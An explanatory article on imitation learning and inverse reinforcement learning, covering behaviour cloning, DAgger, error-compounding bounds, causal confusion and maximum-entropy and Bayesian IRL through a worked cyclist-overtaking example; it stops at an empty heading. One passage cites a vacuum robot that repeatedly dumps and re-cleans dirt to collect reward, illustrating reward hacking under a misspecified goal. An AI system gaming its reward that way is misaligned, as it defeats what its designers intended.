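# Learning from Expert Demonstrations and Inferring Intent from Few Examples

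## What a demonstration is and what can be learned from it

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning or apprenticeship learning, is a family of methods in machine learning and robotics. A system learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it, so nobody has to program the behaviour step by step or write a formula for success. Each recording is called a demonstration. The expert is usually a person but can be an existing control program. The two main approaches are to copy the expert's actions, or to infer what the expert was trying to achieve and pursue that goal.

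Half a minute of driving is one example of a demonstration. A car doing 50 km/h on a two-lane road comes up behind a cyclist. The driver slows to 20 km/h and stays behind the cyclist for twelve seconds while four oncoming cars pass. Once the other lane is empty, the driver pulls out, passes the cyclist with more than 1.5 metres to spare, returns to the original lane and speeds up again. Instruments in the car log its speed, steering and pedal use, and the position of everything nearby.

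The log can serve as a list of actions to copy, such as braking when a cyclist is this close and a car is coming, and steering out when the lane is clear. It can also serve as evidence of a goal. This driver seems to want both to get along the road and to keep away from the cyclist, and gave up twelve seconds to leave the cyclist some extra room. A trade-off is the rate at which an expert gives up some of one aim to get more of another. The log may also be evidence of a limit, if this driver never passes a cyclist with less than 1.5 metres to spare, however late the driver is.

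The difference matters in situations the recording does not cover. Suppose the same driver is rushing a passenger to hospital. If they were trading time against room, they will squeeze past when the hurry is great enough, but if they were keeping to a limit, they will still wait. The half-minute recording fits both accounts because the driver had little to gain from squeezing past that day. A system that copies the actions will also wait, but only because its data contains no information about hurry.

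### The terms

A state describes the situation at one moment, which here means the positions and speeds of the car, the cyclist and the oncoming traffic. An action is what the driver does in that state, such as braking. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, $(s_0, a_0), (s_1, a_1), \dots$, so the half-minute is a single trajectory. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state, including states that no recording contains. A reward function, $R(s, a)$, describes a goal numerically by scoring how good each state or action is.

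Most work in the field joins these pieces in a Markov decision process, or MDP. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five components: the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it can expect to collect,

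$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher value.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so whoever defines the state must include any history that matters. If the driver hung back because the cyclist had wobbled ten seconds before, and the state holds only present positions and speeds, then the reason for the caution is missing from the data and the learner will attribute the caution to something else.

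Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a form for the policy (often a neural network), choose a measure of the gap between predicted and demonstrated actions, and adjust the policy's parameters to minimise that gap. This is essentially how a network learns to label photographs, with states in place of photographs and actions in place of labels.

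Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and looks for a policy that collects more of them. The IRL learner has the trajectories and, in the classical version, the whole MDP except the reward. Gammelli and colleagues explain that most methods alternate between revising the estimate of the reward and finding the policy that does best under it. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour (one that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour), so each method also needs a rule for choosing among them.

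People do not always take the best action, and an inference that treats every action as perfect will stumble over the first slip. The usual answer is to assume a noisily rational expert, who chooses better actions more often, with probability growing exponentially in their value:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a)\big).$$

Here $Q(s, a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards, and the rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the expert favours better actions. Suppose waiting behind the cyclist is worth 2 and squeezing past is worth 1. With $\beta = 0$ the driver picks at random. With $\beta = 1$ they wait 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 5$ more than 99%.

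*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models on people's judgements, calls this the standard model of human decision-making. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive its exponential form by assuming only that a person settles for a satisfactory level of reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models as an alternative. These models, common in marketing research, assume that people always pick what seems best to them but that their valuations fluctuate.

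A constraint is a limit the expert keeps no matter how much they could gain by breaking it. Formally, it removes some actions in some states, and the expert does as well as possible with those that remain. A penalty in the reward function, by contrast, can be outweighed. If a close pass subtracts 100 points, the expert will still make one to gain 101. In ordinary conditions, a steep penalty and a constraint produce the same driving, so they are hard to tell apart in a log.

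### Copying the driver

Copying is attractive because it requires no theory of the expert. A system can learn to copy a driver without anyone specifying what the driver wants, how good they are at getting it, or how the car responds to the wheel.

The best-known early example is ALVINN, a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a modified Chevrolet van from camera images. Pomerleau trained the first version, described in *ALVINN*, on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. This version did not copy human driving, although some accounts say it did. It drove the van along a 400-metre path through the campus woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau attributed its quick development to letting the data, rather than a programmer,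 determine which image features mattered. Half an hour of training produced a fairly successful road follower, while colleagues using traditional image processing had needed many months to reach a similar level.

Learning from a human driver was still only a plan at that point. Pomerleau (1990) later reported, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, that ALVINN learned to steer in under five minutes by watching a person drive.

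When training switched to real driving, the recordings had no examples of getting back to the middle of the road, because a competent driver stays there. A network that drifted off line would therefore meet situations that were not in its training data. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau shifted every camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and calculated the correct steering for each shifted view. Networks trained this way drove on a dirt road, a paved cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

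The driver supplied only one of every fifteen new training examples, and Pomerleau calculated the other fourteen using geometry. This goes somewhat beyond copying, because the calculation builds in part of the goal, which is to get back to the middle of the road. Pomerleau could do this because an engineer can state the goal of road following in a line. There is no comparable formula for how a good driver gets out of a half-finished overtake when a car appears round the bend.

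### Inferring the goal

In 1998, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the inverse problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time, its sensory inputs and a model of its surroundings. According to Arora and Doshi, his motive was partly scientific, because he thought the method could supply models of human and animal behaviour, whose goals are hard to specify by hand.

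They also credit Russell with the main practical argument, that a reward function carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. A small change in how the world responds to actions can make a learned policy useless, but the goal stays the same and the system can make a new plan to reach it. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A robot that copied the expert's turns may fail at a junction the expert never visited, while one that learned the expert's preference for faster roads with fewer stop signs can plan a route through streets absent from every demonstration. A reward function also carries over better to a learner with a different body. A cargo van behind our cyclist needs a longer gap in the traffic than a small car does, so the car driver's timing is wrong for the van even if the goal is right.

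In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) formalised the problem and characterised the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. They then gave three algorithms for choosing one of these functions. Two required the expert's entire policy, while the third worked from a finite set of trajectories, which is closer to real conditions.

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to use IRL without identifying the true reward function. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right-hand lane or colliding with another car, with weights that express the expert's trade-offs. Their algorithm looks for a policy, or a mixture of policies, whose expected total of each feature over a drive matches the expert's. If the totals match,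 the learner earns the same expected reward as the expert under any weights, including the expert's own, which the algorithm may never recover.

They tested the algorithm in a driving simulator. One of the two drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous, and each time the algorithm produced a policy that visibly drove in the same style. In one style, the driver kept to the right-hand verge and came back onto the road to hit cars. In another, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other traffic. Both demonstrations had the same collision figure, 0.0600, so a count of collisions could not have told them apart. But the inferred weight on collisions was 0.1079 for the first style, the largest of the six weights reported for it, and only 0.0094 for the second, where the weight on being in the middle lane was 0.8126. This difference is only suggestive,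 because the theory guarantees the learner's performance but not the weights, and there was no record of the true reward function to check them against.

A second experiment compared the algorithm directly with three copying methods. On a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, with a reward function that the experimenters knew, the algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few trajectories, far fewer than the copying methods needed. However, the set-up favoured inference, because the true reward had exactly the form that the algorithm assumed, and the simplest copying method moved at random in any square where it had not seen the expert.

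Inference also requires the learner to have a model of its surroundings, or some way of trying things out in them, and to solve a planning problem repeatedly. Abbeel and Ng's method also needs a suitable list of features. If the list includes the distance to cars but not to bicycles, no choice of weights will describe our driver properly.

### Why alignment researchers took the problem up

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, became interested in demonstrations because people's aims are easier to show than to write down. Abbeel and Ng give the example of motorway driving, where a driver balances speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a mild preference for the middle lane and a reluctance to keep changing lanes. Both could drive competently, but neither believed they could write a reward function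 for driving well. The aims are fairly easy to list, but it is hard to specify how much weight each should get against the others. An expert's behaviour reflects those weights whether or not the expert could state them.

Errors in a written goal can also have bad effects that its author did not foresee. In an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again, which no sensible demonstration of housework would include.

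Learning from demonstrations still requires some assumptions about what people want. IRL assumes that a reward function can represent the expert's aims. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* disputes this, arguing that people act for reasons that a utility function does not fully capture. Our driver may have waited because the cyclist has as much right to the road as anyone else. A weight on clearance could reproduce the waiting without capturing that reason. The omission would show only where the weight and the reason call for different behavior, such as at a junction where the cyclist has priority and distance is not the issue.

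Six kinds of evidence bear on how much a system can learn by either route: mathematical results, simulations with a known answer, robot experiments, experiments with people, training experiments on language models, and records of professionals at work. Each kind supports some conclusions and not others. A theorem about noisily rational drivers covers every driver who fits the assumption, but it does not establish how many real drivers do. In a simulation, researchers can check the inferred goal against the one they gave the driver, though the driver is only as lifelike as they made it. A log from a real road records real driving, but nobody has the driver's true reward function to compare with the inferred one.

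## Mathematical results on copying an expert's actions

A copied policy can have a very low error rate on the expert's recordings and still drive badly. Pomerleau found that ALVINN's recordings had no examples of getting back to the middle of the road, and this gap also lets small errors grow. Suppose a copy of our driver steers a little too far towards the oncoming lane while following the cyclist. The car is now half a metre further out than the driver ever went, so the next choice is closer to a guess, and a second error is more likely than the first was. That error takes the car further out still, where the recordings help even less.

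Distribution shift is the difference between the situations a system trained on and those it encounters in use. A program that labels photographs does not cause this shift itself, because a wrong label on one picture does not affect which picture comes next.

### How fast the errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the copy $\hat\pi$ picks a different action from the expert $\pi^*$ in a state the expert visits. Let the task last $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. Then

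$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \epsilon T^2.$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square informally. The copy makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never recovers, it loses reward on all the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. So there are $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and each mistake can lose the reward from up to $T$ steps.

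With an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, the chance of making no errors is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the copy never recovers from an error, it loses an average of 37 steps, counting the error and every step after it. The bound is weaker than this. It gives $\epsilon T^2 = 100$ lost steps, so even a copy that fails at every step would satisfy it. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound falls to 10 lost steps, while the average is about 5. If the task is twice as long, the error rate must be a quarter as large to keep the same bound.

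This growth is a worst case, but it does occur in some problems, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Many tasks are easier. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests interpreting $T$ as the length of time over which one mistake can propagate, which may be much shorter than the task. For driving on a wide, empty road, that might be a second or two.

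### Asking the expert about the copy's own mistakes

The bound improves if the expert also labels the states that the copy reaches. Suppose the copy disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in those states, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,\epsilon\, T.$$

The proof compares a run that the copy controls throughout with one where the expert controls the last step, then the last two, and so on until the expert controls every step. Each run differs from the next only in who chooses one action. The copy's choice differs from the expert's with probability $\epsilon$ on average, and each difference adds at most $u$ to the total cost, so over $T$ comparisons the expected extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, $u$ is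 at most 1, and the worked example now gives one extra error in 100 steps.

The value of $u$ is small for a drift towards the centre line, which a competent driver corrects in a moment, but it can be as large as the rest of the journey for pulling out in front of an oncoming car, because by then even the expert cannot recover. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that when $u$ grows in proportion to $T$, the advantage over behaviour cloning disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves a matching negative result by constructing problems in which a learner that can question the expert does no better than behaviour cloning.

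Ross and colleagues' algorithm for collecting these labels, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), is a loop:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy do the task, and log the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states. The answers serve only as labels, and the car does not carry them out.
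4. Add the new labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Return to step 2. After enough rounds, keep whichever policy does best in validation.

With unlimited trajectories in each round, the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to $uT$. After that many rounds, at least one policy, not necessarily the last, has an extra cost of about $u\,\epsilon_N T$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected over $N$ rounds. If no available policy does well on all these states, $\epsilon_N$ is large and the guarantee is weak. The proof also requires either a strongly convex training loss or another learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy. Neural networks generally do not meet this requirement, although Bagnell reports that the approach works well in practice without it.

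Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, with a person demonstrating the steering. A policy trained only on the person's laps did not improve as they added more laps, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries. According to Bagnell, the kart fell off three or four times a lap. After 15 rounds of DAgger with about 1,000 examples each, it no longer fell off. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy trained on its recorded play sometimes got stuck against an obstacle, a position absent from the recordings.

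*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) reports a more recent robotics experiment that separates the effect of which states are labeled from the effect of how many labels there are. A policy trained on 26,373 labels from its teacher's own trajectories succeeded 66.7% of the time. With the same number of labels, but including states the learner had reached, success rose to 87.8%. Increasing the teacher-only data to 111,555 labels raised success to only 78.8%. The experiment covers one task and one teacher, but the gap is large and in the direction the theory predicts.

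### Learning from interventions

DAgger is difficult for human experts to use. In driving, for example, they have to indicate how they would steer while the car does something else, so they never feel the effect of their own corrections, and their answers come late and overshoot. Some versions switch control back and forth between person and machine, which *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes as making the system oscillate. HG-DAgger lets the expert decide when to switch. The expert watches, takes over when the state becomes unsafe, and hands back control afterwards. With ThriftyDAgger, the robot instead asks for help when several trained policies choose different actions or when its estimated chance of finishing the task is low, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

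HG-DAgger learns only from the stretches in which the expert is driving. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, argue that the stretches in which the expert doesn't intervene are also informative. They assume that the expert regards some set of states and actions as good enough, and takes over as soon as the learner leaves that set. States and actions well before a takeover therefore count as good enough, those just before it count as bad, and the expert's own actions show how to recover.

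The learner fits a cost score $Q(s,a)$ to all three. The score must be below a threshold $B$ for good-enough actions and above $B$ for bad ones. Wherever the expert was in control, the expert's action must score lower than any alternative. The policy picks the lowest-scoring action in each state. For scores that are convex in their parameters, the method has a proven guarantee of the same type as DAgger's. A policy trained only on the recoveries can copy them perfectly and still keep getting into situations that require recovery, because its training doesn't reward avoiding them.

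The experiment used a one-tenth-scale car learning a sharp right turn from a human supervisor. Behaviour cloning still led to collisions after 1,680 expert samples. HG-DAgger reached collision-free driving with 223 expert samples and the new method with 311, so the silent stretches did not save the supervisor any work here. They did make the driving smoother. The final HG-DAgger policy weaved, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for the human.

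The assumption that silence means approval can fail when a supervisor is distracted, because the learner will record whatever it was doing as acceptable. In a simulated race where the supervising program scored similar-looking states inconsistently, both intervention methods learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Learning also suffered when simulated experts stepped in very readily, which kept the learner from encountering its own mistakes, or almost never, which taught it nothing.

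Still, an instructor's silence can provide information that ordinary demonstrations leave out. The half-minute recording of our driver did not show whether 1.5 metres was a limit or just a comfortable distance. An instructor who sits quietly while a learner passes cyclists at 1.6 metres but grabs the wheel at 1.4 gives much better evidence of where the limit is.

### When copying alone is enough

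For over a decade the $\epsilon T^2$ bound was the standard argument against plain behaviour cloning. In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved that, under certain conditions, cloning has no such dependence on the length of the task and no interactive method can improve on it in the worst case. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the result. Suppose the expert is deterministic, the expert's policy is one of a finite set $\Pi$ of candidates, and the learner picks the candidate that makes the $n$ recordings most probable. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the extra cost is at most of order

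$$R\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the most reward a whole run can bring. $T$ does not appear.

Suppose a candidate would depart from the expert somewhere in 2% of the expert's runs. The chance that 1,000 recordings include none of those runs is $0.98^{1000}$, about two in a billion. Even with a million such candidates, the chance that any of them fits all the recordings is under 0.2%. So a candidate that fits them all almost certainly matches the expert from start to finish in at least 98% of runs, however long the runs are. The newer bound counts whole runs in this way, while the older one starts from an error rate per step and has to allow for those errors falling in different runs.

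Long tasks can still be harder to learn. If the policy uses a separate rule for every step, the number of candidate policies multiplies with each step, so $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$. $R$ also grows with $T$ if the reward accumulates step by step. The expert's policy must also be among the candidates. This condition fails if, for example, a driver responds to the sound of a car that the cameras cannot see, because no function of the camera images can match the driver's policy.

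Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) had already sorted problems along these lines in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. When the learner's policies include the expert's, they recommend collecting plenty of data and cloning. They found that the benchmarks then in common use were all this easy, which may explain why cloning looked better in papers than in real driving. When the learner cannot represent the expert's policy and some states never occur in the demonstrations, they consider an interactive expert necessary. In intermediate problems, the expert visits every state at least occasionally. A simulator can then show which states the learner will reach, and reweighting the demonstrations to match those states brings the performance gap back to order $\epsilon T$ without querying the expert again.

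Sriraman and colleagues drop a different assumption, that the recordings are free of errors. At each step, a random process replaces the expert's intended action with probability $\eta$, and the learner must do as well as the expert would have done without these slips. The number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the task length $T$, roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$. With slips on 10% of steps and a 100-step task, only about one recording in 38,000 has none. If the learner can ask the same slip-prone expert what to do in states the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds needed grows only as $T^2$. This result assumes the learner knows how often and in what way the expert slips, which Sriraman and colleagues call unrealistic. Their version for unknown slips requires a deterministic expert and slips that are not too frequent. Both versions address only random slips, so the learner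 will still copy a consistent mistake, such as a driver always following too closely, because it is part of the expert's policy.

### Steering angles and other continuous actions

Counting the runs that match the expert exactly makes sense when the actions are "brake" and "don't brake", but not when the action is a steering angle, which is continuous. If the driver steers at 2.00 degrees and the copy at 2.01, that counts as a mismatch, and small differences like this will occur at every step of every run.

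In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that compounding errors can be worse when actions are continuous. They studied systems in which the effect of any nudge dies away exponentially fast, both when the system is left alone and when the expert is in control. The expert is smooth and deterministic. Yet for some of these problems, any smooth, deterministic copy has a larger error in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a deviation that grew by 10% a step would go from one millimetre to nearly 14 metres in 100 steps.

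The proof considers two possible systems, each with its own dynamics and its own expert. The learner has too few demonstrations to tell which system it is in, and the way one expert controls its system would destabilise the other. Both systems are stable when left alone, so the learner could avoid this danger by doing nothing, but then it would not be imitating the expert. If it does imitate, it risks destabilising its own system. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually outperformed every learned policy.

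The result covers any method that learns from recordings alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without further access to the environment, so inferring the goal is not enough to avoid the problem. Knowing the physics does help, because it removes the ambiguity between the two worlds. Expert data spread widely enough around the usual path also helps, and Pomerleau's shifted camera images provided something similar for ALVINN. More complicated policies can avoid the problem too, such as those that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking). But if the system itself is unstable, exponential growth is provably unavoidable in the worst case for any learner restricted to recordings.

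Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analysed the low-level controller that moves a robot arm to the positions a policy requests. If errors are independent and have no extreme outliers, the bound on the risk of failure depends on the prediction error multiplied by how much the controller amplifies it. The bound is tightest for soft, heavily damped controllers and loosest for stiff, lightly damped ones, so a policy can have a lower prediction error than another and still be more likely to fail.

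Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, used 90 simulated tasks to test explanations for the success of chunking. A policy that chose one action at a time, but based it on an observation several steps old, did as well as chunking or better, so committing to a sequence was not essential on these tasks. They also found that the human demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier. This fits poorly with the assumption, made in most of the theorems above, that the expert's action is a response to the present state.

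### Predicting the expert from the wrong cue

A copy can also fail because it predicts the expert's actions from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks learning to drive from the same recordings. One sees only the road, and the other also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both predict the driver's braking well, but the second has learned to brake when the light is on. When it drives on its own, it never starts braking, because the light comes on only after it brakes.

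Previous actions are a common source of this problem. Suppose our driver's half-minute log has ten entries a second, 300 in all, and the driver changes action five times: slowing down, settling behind the cyclist, pulling out, moving back in and speeding up. The rule "do whatever you did last" agrees with about 295 of the 300 entries, or 98%, but it is wrong every time the driver decides to do something different.

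De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in several standard control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the learner's input. In *Pong*, this made the policy better at predicting held-out demonstrations but worse at playing. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and others in *Grand Theft Auto V*. Networks given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than networks without it, but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the others. Results varied widely between runs, though the networks given the path also did worse on distance covered and human interventions.

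Their remedy is to train a single network that can act on any subset of the available cues, then find the right subset. The learner either tries different subsets in the environment to see which earns more reward, or asks the expert about the states where the choice of subset most changes the action. Both approaches need information beyond the original recordings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a method that uses only the recordings but relies on knowing in advance that the misleading cue is the previous action.

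In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer and colleagues dispute the diagnosis. They see ordinary distribution shift, made worse by feedback from one action to the next, and argue that if the learner observes everything relevant, cloning would reach the right policy given unlimited data covering every situation. That is correct, but expert recordings do not cover every situation. For example, no amount of normal driving includes a driver braking when necessary in a car with a broken brake light. The two accounts therefore differ little in practice when the only available remedy is more of the same recordings. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot-learning design in which copying part of the input solves the training problem exactly, so extra data cannot remove the shortcut. It also notes that, apart from querying the expert during use, which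 is expensive, each known case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another case.

### Flawed experts and rare dangers

Nearly all of these theorems compare the copy with the expert's recorded behaviour. If a driver habitually passes cyclists at 60 centimetres, a perfect copy will do the same, and its extra cost relative to the driver is zero. The classical bounds hold for any cost function within the stated range, including costs the expert never thought about, such as how frightened the cyclist is. But they only establish that the copy will frighten cyclists about as much as the expert does. Sriraman and colleagues set a higher standard, which is the expert's behaviour with only the random slips removed.

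The other omission is where the errors fall. An error rate of 1% over 10,000 steps means 100 wrong actions. The rate is the same whether these are scattered along an empty road, where they might go unnoticed, or fall on the 100 steps in which an oncoming car was close. The interactive bound accounts for danger only through $u$, the worst cost of a single mistake. Because one value of $u$ has to cover every state the copy reaches, a single unrecoverable situation is enough to make it as large as the rest of the run and bring back the dependence on $T^2$. Engineers can give dangerous states extra weight in training or test them separately if they know which states those are.

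Using these bounds to certify that a learned policy will keep to a limit the expert never breaks is even harder, because they concern expected cost. A policy that agrees with our driver on 99% of steps could still come within 1.5 metres of the cyclist on every overtake.

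## Calculating the likely goal from a few actions

A learner needs two things to infer the driver's goal from the half-minute log: a formula that scores how well each possible goal fits the log, and a rule for choosing among goals that fit equally well. The three standard methods share much of their mathematics and differ mainly in that rule.

### Matching the expert's totals

With the weighted sum of features that Abbeel and Ng use as a reward, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, the value of a policy is

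$$V^{\pi} = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right],$$

where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the policy's expected total of each feature, with later amounts discounted. Their algorithm matches these to the expert's totals, $\mu_E$, in four steps:

1. Estimate $\mu_E$ by averaging over the demonstrations. Pick any starting policy and work out its totals.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin $t$. In symbols, maximise $t$ subject to $w \cdot \mu_E \ge w \cdot \mu^{(j)} + t$ for every earlier policy $j$.
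3. If $t$ is below a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise find the best policy under these weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Suppose there are two features, time at full speed and time within 1.5 metres of the cyclist, and our driver's totals are 6 and 0. The starting policy leaves the car parked, with totals of 0 and 0. It differs from the driver only in speed, so the first weights reward speed alone. The best policy under those weights drives past the cyclist at full speed without keeping its distance, with totals of 9 and 3. The next weights must score the driver above both policies. Weights of about 0.32 on speed and −0.95 on closeness give the widest margin, with 1.9 points for the driver and zero for the other two. A policy that waits as the driver did now scores well, and the loop stops once the policy's totals are close enough to the driver's.

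Any penalty for closeness larger than the reward for speed would have explained the waiting. The factor of three comes from the margin rule and the alternatives the algorithm happened to try.

The algorithm returns a collection of policies. A person can inspect them and pick one, or a program can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run. Abbeel and Ng also proved how many demonstrations are enough for the learner to come within $\epsilon$ of the expert with probability $1-\delta$:

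$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log\frac{2k}{\delta},$$

where $k$ is the number of features. With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible reward and 95% confidence, this comes to about 19,000 demonstrations. Their driving simulator had 15 features, yet one demonstration of each style was enough there. The bound has to cover the worst case, and the simulator was evidently far from it.

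### Spreading probability over whole paths

Many different mixtures of policies can have the same totals as the expert, and Abbeel and Ng give no reason to prefer one to another. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one while modelling the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's totals, they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. Any other choice would favour some paths for reasons that the data do not contain. When actions have certain outcomes, the distribution has the form

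$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $\zeta$ is a path, $f_\zeta$ its feature totals, $\theta$ the weights, and $Z(\theta)$ the sum of the numerator over all paths. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and a path worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely.

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. The direction in which to adjust them is simply the expert's average totals minus the totals the model predicts:

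$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta .$$

Each round of the loop calculates how often the model would visit each state, using one sweep backwards from the possible end points and one forwards from the start. It then raises the weight of features the expert collects more of than the model does, and lowers the weight of those the expert collects less of. The loop stops when the totals match. When each action's outcome is certain, the search cannot get stuck on a lower peak, because there is only one. When outcomes are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

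The method has trouble when the expert never does something. Our driver's total for close passes is zero, but under any finite penalty the model gives close passes some probability, so every round increases the penalty. Only something outside the data can stop this, such as a cap on the weights or a limit on the number of rounds. The size of the learned penalty will then depend more on that cap or limit than on the driver's behavior.

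### Keeping every goal in play

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do not settle on one set of weights. They start with a prior, which is a probability for each reward function before seeing any behaviour, and update it using the noisily rational model of the expert. In the form that later papers use,

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,b))}.$$

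Here $D$ is the set of recorded states and actions, and $Q^*_R$ is, as before, the value of an action if $R$ is the reward function. The result, called the posterior, gives higher probability to reward functions that were plausible to begin with and that give the recorded actions higher values than their alternatives.

The prior can be uniform, or it can encode knowledge of the task. If most states probably don't matter, the prior can concentrate each state's reward near zero. For a dungeon game, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior in which similar states tend to have related rewards, because whether a door is locked makes no difference once the player has the treasure. They also proved that one of Ng and Russell's algorithms from 2000 is equivalent to choosing the most probable reward function under a particular implicit prior, provided the expert's policy is optimal and fully known.

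There are usually far too many reward functions to list, so a program samples them:

1. Pick a reward function at random and find the best policy for it.
2. Change the reward slightly, and check whether the same policy is still the best. If it isn't, repair it with a few steps of planning.
3. If the new reward function is more probable than the old one, move to it. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
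4. Repeat many times, recording where the walk has been.

After enough steps, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. A learner that needs a single policy can average the sampled reward functions and plan for the average. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this policy minimises the expected loss relative to the best policy for the true reward. Planning for the most probable reward function instead can be a poor choice when the posterior has several separate peaks.

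Planning takes most of the computation, since the basic method may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times, according to *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists have the same difficulty, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because they estimate people's preferences with essentially the same formula, which they call the logit model. With enough computing power, the approach can still be used at a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips rather than a handful of actions, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

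### A walker on a grid

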